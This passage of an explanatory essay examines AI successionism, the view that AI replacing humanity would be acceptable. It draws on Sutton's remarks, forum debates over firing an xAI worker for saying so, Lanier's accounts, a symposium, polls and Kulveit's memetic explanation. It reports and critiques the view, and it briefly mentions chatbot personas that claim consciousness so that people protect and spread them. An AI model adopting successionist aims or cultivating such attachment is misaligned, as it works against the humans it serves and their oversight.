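No response to Druggan from Sutton, Faggella or any other well-known successionist has surfaced, but Sutton has said something similar. In a Wall Street Journal essay of October 2025, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, David A. Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, that March, answered that human DNA isn't sacred and that most species die out eventually. He said "I think it would be OK" if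 humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Druggan's "that's ok" has no such condition, at least in the surviving lines.

Slashdot readers argued about the view in general and didn't mention Druggan. One called people who hold it traitors to their species, and another replied that such accusations are tribal. A third suspected that talk of AI winning a fair competition was a cover for billionaires who wanted machines to do the work and everyone else to starve. Someone then asked why a superintelligence would obey billionaires. If it did, a few humans would still be in charge, and AI would not have succeeded humanity.

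### Whether the opinion should cost someone a job

No named person appears to have defended Druggan's right to post what he did. The arguments about dismissal come from two discussions on the Latenode forum. Neither mentions him, so they show only what forum users thought about this kind of firing in general.

In the discussion *Worker at xAI fired for tweet about human extinction*, the original poster thought firing someone over a tweet seemed quite severe and asked whether the employee was senior. A participant replied that an engineer at their own company had called its products "digital poison", and that HR hadn't hesitated. This reply is about reputation, and would apply equally to an employee with embarrassing opinions about religion or football. It gives no special reason to worry about what AI developers think of extinction.

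An anonymous poster in *Company worker terminated after controversial social media post about AI replacing humans* claimed that extreme views often appear after people have spent years in AI research, as if the setting made human extinction look like a mere side effect. The poster argued that nuclear power and aviation use psychological evaluations to keep out people with dangerous attitudes, and that AI companies should do the same.

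This concern has some merit, because much of an engineer's work consists of small judgements that no manager checks, such as whether to run one more test or report an odd result. Someone who thinks it would be all right if AI replaced us has one less reason to be careful. But Druggan said he would prefer coexistence, which is a reason to be careful. The danger also depends on the job. Someone who decides whether a model is safe to release has far more chances to endanger people than someone who maintains billing software, and no document shows which kind of work Druggan did.

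Screening would be harder than the comparison with aviation suggests. Doctors who examine pilots mainly look for conditions that could impair their flying, and they don't ask about ethical views. An AI company would have to decide which opinions disqualify a candidate. If it excluded everyone willing to run some risk of extinction, it would have to exclude Musk. If it excluded only people who would accept extinction itself, it would depend on candidates answering honestly.

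Dismissals make honest answers less likely. A comment in the same Latenode discussion complains that "We won't know what they really think until they slip up", but firing people who slip up teaches their colleagues to be more discreet. According to Benjamin De Kraker's account in Windows Central, xAI gave him an ultimatum over his ranking of coding models, which would already give a cautious employee reason to keep larger opinions private. Managers can also fire people who worry about safety, as Devin Kim alleges happened to him in the lawsuit described in Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

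The free speech guarantee in the US Constitution restrains the government, not private employers, so whether to exclude people who hold this view is mostly a question of fairness and prudence. There is a good case for excluding them from a few jobs. For example, a company could reasonably refuse to put someone who accepts human extinction in charge of preventing it. For most other jobs, it would do better to require several people to approve a risky release and to protect anyone who reports a problem. Those safeguards also reduce the risk from employees who don't disclose their views.

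### How many AI developers hold the view

The best-known testimony comes from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft but doesn't speak for it. In a New Yorker essay of March 2025, he mentioned a "crazy" idea then circulating at AI conferences that having children makes people too loyal to their own species. He told Price that AI researchers often talk this way over dinner and at parties. Some of them, he said, feel that humans ought to get out of the way of AI and that a "mind virus" makes people favour humans instead. He thought that few people believed this but that those who did held very influential positions.

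Lanier has spent decades among these people, and he reports conversations he took part in. But how often he hears the view is weak evidence of how many people hold it. He gave Price no figures, and he disapproves of the idea, which may make the conversations stick in his memory. A few talkative believers could also bring it up at many dinners, and people enjoy debating outrageous ideas that they don't hold.

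It is easier to check how influential the people associated with this view are than how many people hold it. Larry Page co-founded Google, and Sutton's research helped shape modern AI. But influence over a field doesn't give someone control over what it builds, and a researcher can be famous for technical work without colleagues sharing his views on extinction.

Price first came across the view when a repost of Sutton appeared in his X feed, and he then looked for others who held it. He calls it a niche position with influential believers. A search like his can show that such people exist, but not what share of the field they make up, because he was looking for believers and had no reason to count everyone else.

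Sigal Samuel's Vox article of May 2026 describes a "Worthy Successor" symposium held in New York in September 2025, which staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Their presence shows that the subject interests some people at leading AI companies, but not that they agreed with the view, since people also go to such events out of curiosity, to meet others in the field or to argue with the speakers. Even if the guests did agree, we could infer little about their colleagues. If one in a hundred people at a company of 4,000 were successionists, there would be 40 of them, enough to fill a seminar room.

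Public statements can also make the view look rarer than it is, because employees who hold it may stay silent to protect their jobs or to avoid being called traitors to the species. Nobody knows whether this effect is larger than that of outspoken believers, who make the view look more common.

An anonymous survey of a random sample of AI developers would help show how common the view is, but no survey asking whether they would accept AI replacing humanity has surfaced. Researchers have asked AI experts how likely they think human extinction is, but those answers don't show whether the experts would accept it, since someone who puts the chance at 50 per cent may be devoting a career to preventing it.

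The results of such a survey would depend heavily on its wording. A respondent might accept a future in which people freely chose to have no children and left conscious AIs behind, but be horrified by one in which AIs killed everyone. A single question about whether AI should "succeed" humanity would group that person with people who accept both. The survey would also need to separate people who would welcome replacement from those who, like Druggan, say they would prefer coexistence but think superintelligence is worth the risk.

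### Public concern about extinction

Most Americans would probably not share the calm of Lanier's dinner companions. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*).

The figure combines people who are very concerned about extinction with those who are only somewhat concerned, and people can be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely. The figure also does not show whether people think replacement by AI could ever be acceptable. Druggan has said he would rather humans survived, so someone who shares his preferences could truthfully answer "somewhat concerned".

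The remaining respondents shouldn't be counted as successionists either, since many of them may think that AI will never be powerful enough to threaten anyone, or that engineers will keep it safe. The poll covers the general public, so finding out how far developers differ from everyone else would require asking both groups the same question.

### Why the view might spread

The researcher Jan Kulveit proposed an explanation in October 2025, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He treats ideas as memes, units of culture that people copy, alter and pass on, and asks why this view might spread whether or not it is true. He starts from a theory that the brain is a machine for making predictions. People feel discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, when two of their deeply held beliefs conflict. An idea that removes the conflict brings relief, and it can spread quickly if many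 people feel the same discomfort.

Kulveit finds several sources of this discomfort in AI. Many people who build it know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet they want to think of themselves as good. It is sad to think about becoming obsolete, and dreadful to think about extinction. People also want to be on the winning side of history. Centuries of experience have taught them that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this technology might kill them.

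Successionism relieves all of this at once. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, its builders are heroes, the future will be good, and anyone who resists is on the wrong side of history. Kulveit thinks people assemble the view from ideas already in circulation, such as disgust at human cruelty, opposition to speciesism, and the belief that progress is unstoppable. He also thinks chatbots may help spread softer versions of it. When a chatbot personality claims to be conscious, people can become protective of it and help it spread, but AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products deny being conscious. He doesn't predict which pressure will be stronger.

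Kulveit says developers become successionists less often than they settle on other comforting thoughts, such as that the risk is low or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first. But he expects the discomfort to be greatest among people close to the work, and to grow as human-level AI approaches. If he is right, successionism should be more common inside AI companies than among other programmers, and should become more so. A survey could test this, but a positive result could have other explanations, such as that people who already prize intelligence above everything else are more likely to take jobs in AI.

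Some readers doubted that successionists feel much distress. One suggested that most successionists trust in progress so completely that they never seriously consider the dangers. Another, who defended building powerful AI, said they didn't work in the field and so lacked the motive Kulveit describes. This reader argued that humans will probably destroy themselves with or without AI, and that a powerful AI could at least preserve itself, so building one offers the best chance that some intelligence survives. The argument depends on a bleak forecast about humanity, and someone could accept it without being comforted by it. Nothing in Druggan's exchange shows whether he was ever distressed about AI.

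Another reader objected that explaining why a belief is appealing does not show that it is false. The same method would work against people who fear AI. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that their view attracts them partly because it feels like a secret, momentous insight. Kulveit had said at the start that he was setting truth aside, but he also calls successionism false and dangerous. The reader found it suspicious that he used psychology to explain a view he rejects, when its holders might have reasoned their way to it.

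Kulveit replied that questions about ultimate value are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and tend to choose ones that suit what they already believe. He added that close to zero philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses. At least one philosopher, Shiller, has made a careful case for something similar, though his argument for replacement is not among Kulveit's examples.

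The objection is right that the reason people hold a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, but Kulveit's account could still affect how much weight to give other people's agreement. If developers accept successionism because it comforts them, the fact that many clever people accept it is poor evidence for it, though their arguments would still need answers. Similarly, the developers Lanier describes, who attribute a parent's attachment to humanity to a mind virus, may be right about where the attachment comes from, but that would not show that the parent is wrong.
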